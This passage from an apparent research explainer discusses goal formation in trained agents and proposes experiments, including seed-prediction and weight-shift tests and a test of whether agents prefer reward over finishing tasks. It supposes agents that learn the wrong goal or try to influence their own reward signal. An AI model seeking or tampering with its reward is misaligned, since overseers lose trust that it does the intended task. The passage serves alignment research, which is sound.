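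Another reader argued that path dependence might be low for a model's score but moderate to high for its internal representations. In Hanabi, agents with incompatible conventions scored equally well, which is consistent with this view, although conventions are not goals.

### What evidence would distinguish the views

Variation between seeds is not enough to show that early habits become goals. Hebbar and Hubinger propose a test for an agent that ends up with the wrong goal in half of its runs. Researchers would pause each run early, predict its final goal and then let it finish. If early training has no bearing on the outcome, about half of the predictions should be right. Guessing would get at least 18 of 20 right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so 20 runs would be enough to detect a strong effect.

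A second test would shift the weights of a half-trained network slightly towards the other goal. If the goal is stable, further training should reverse this shift, but a much larger shift should switch the network to the other goal permanently. In both tests, researchers would also need to control which policy gathers the data to show whether the agent's own data were responsible.

To show that goals converge, researchers would need to give agents deliberately different early training and find that they still make the same choices in tests that separate the candidate goals. Ordinary scores can't show this. In the discussion of Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk noted that equivalence is hard to prove, because two models count as equivalent only if they behave alike on practically all inputs. Rare exceptions are also easy to miss, like the one agent in 512 that preferred a white gem.

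To show that training produces reward optimisers, researchers would have to offer an agent a clear choice between a higher reward and a completed task. Turner has said it would count against his prediction if an agent chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This would have to happen after standard training, in which the agent was neither told to maximise reward nor given examples of doing so. One way to meet his stricter version of the test is to get the same result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, because a model could otherwise be imitating stories about machines that seek reward.
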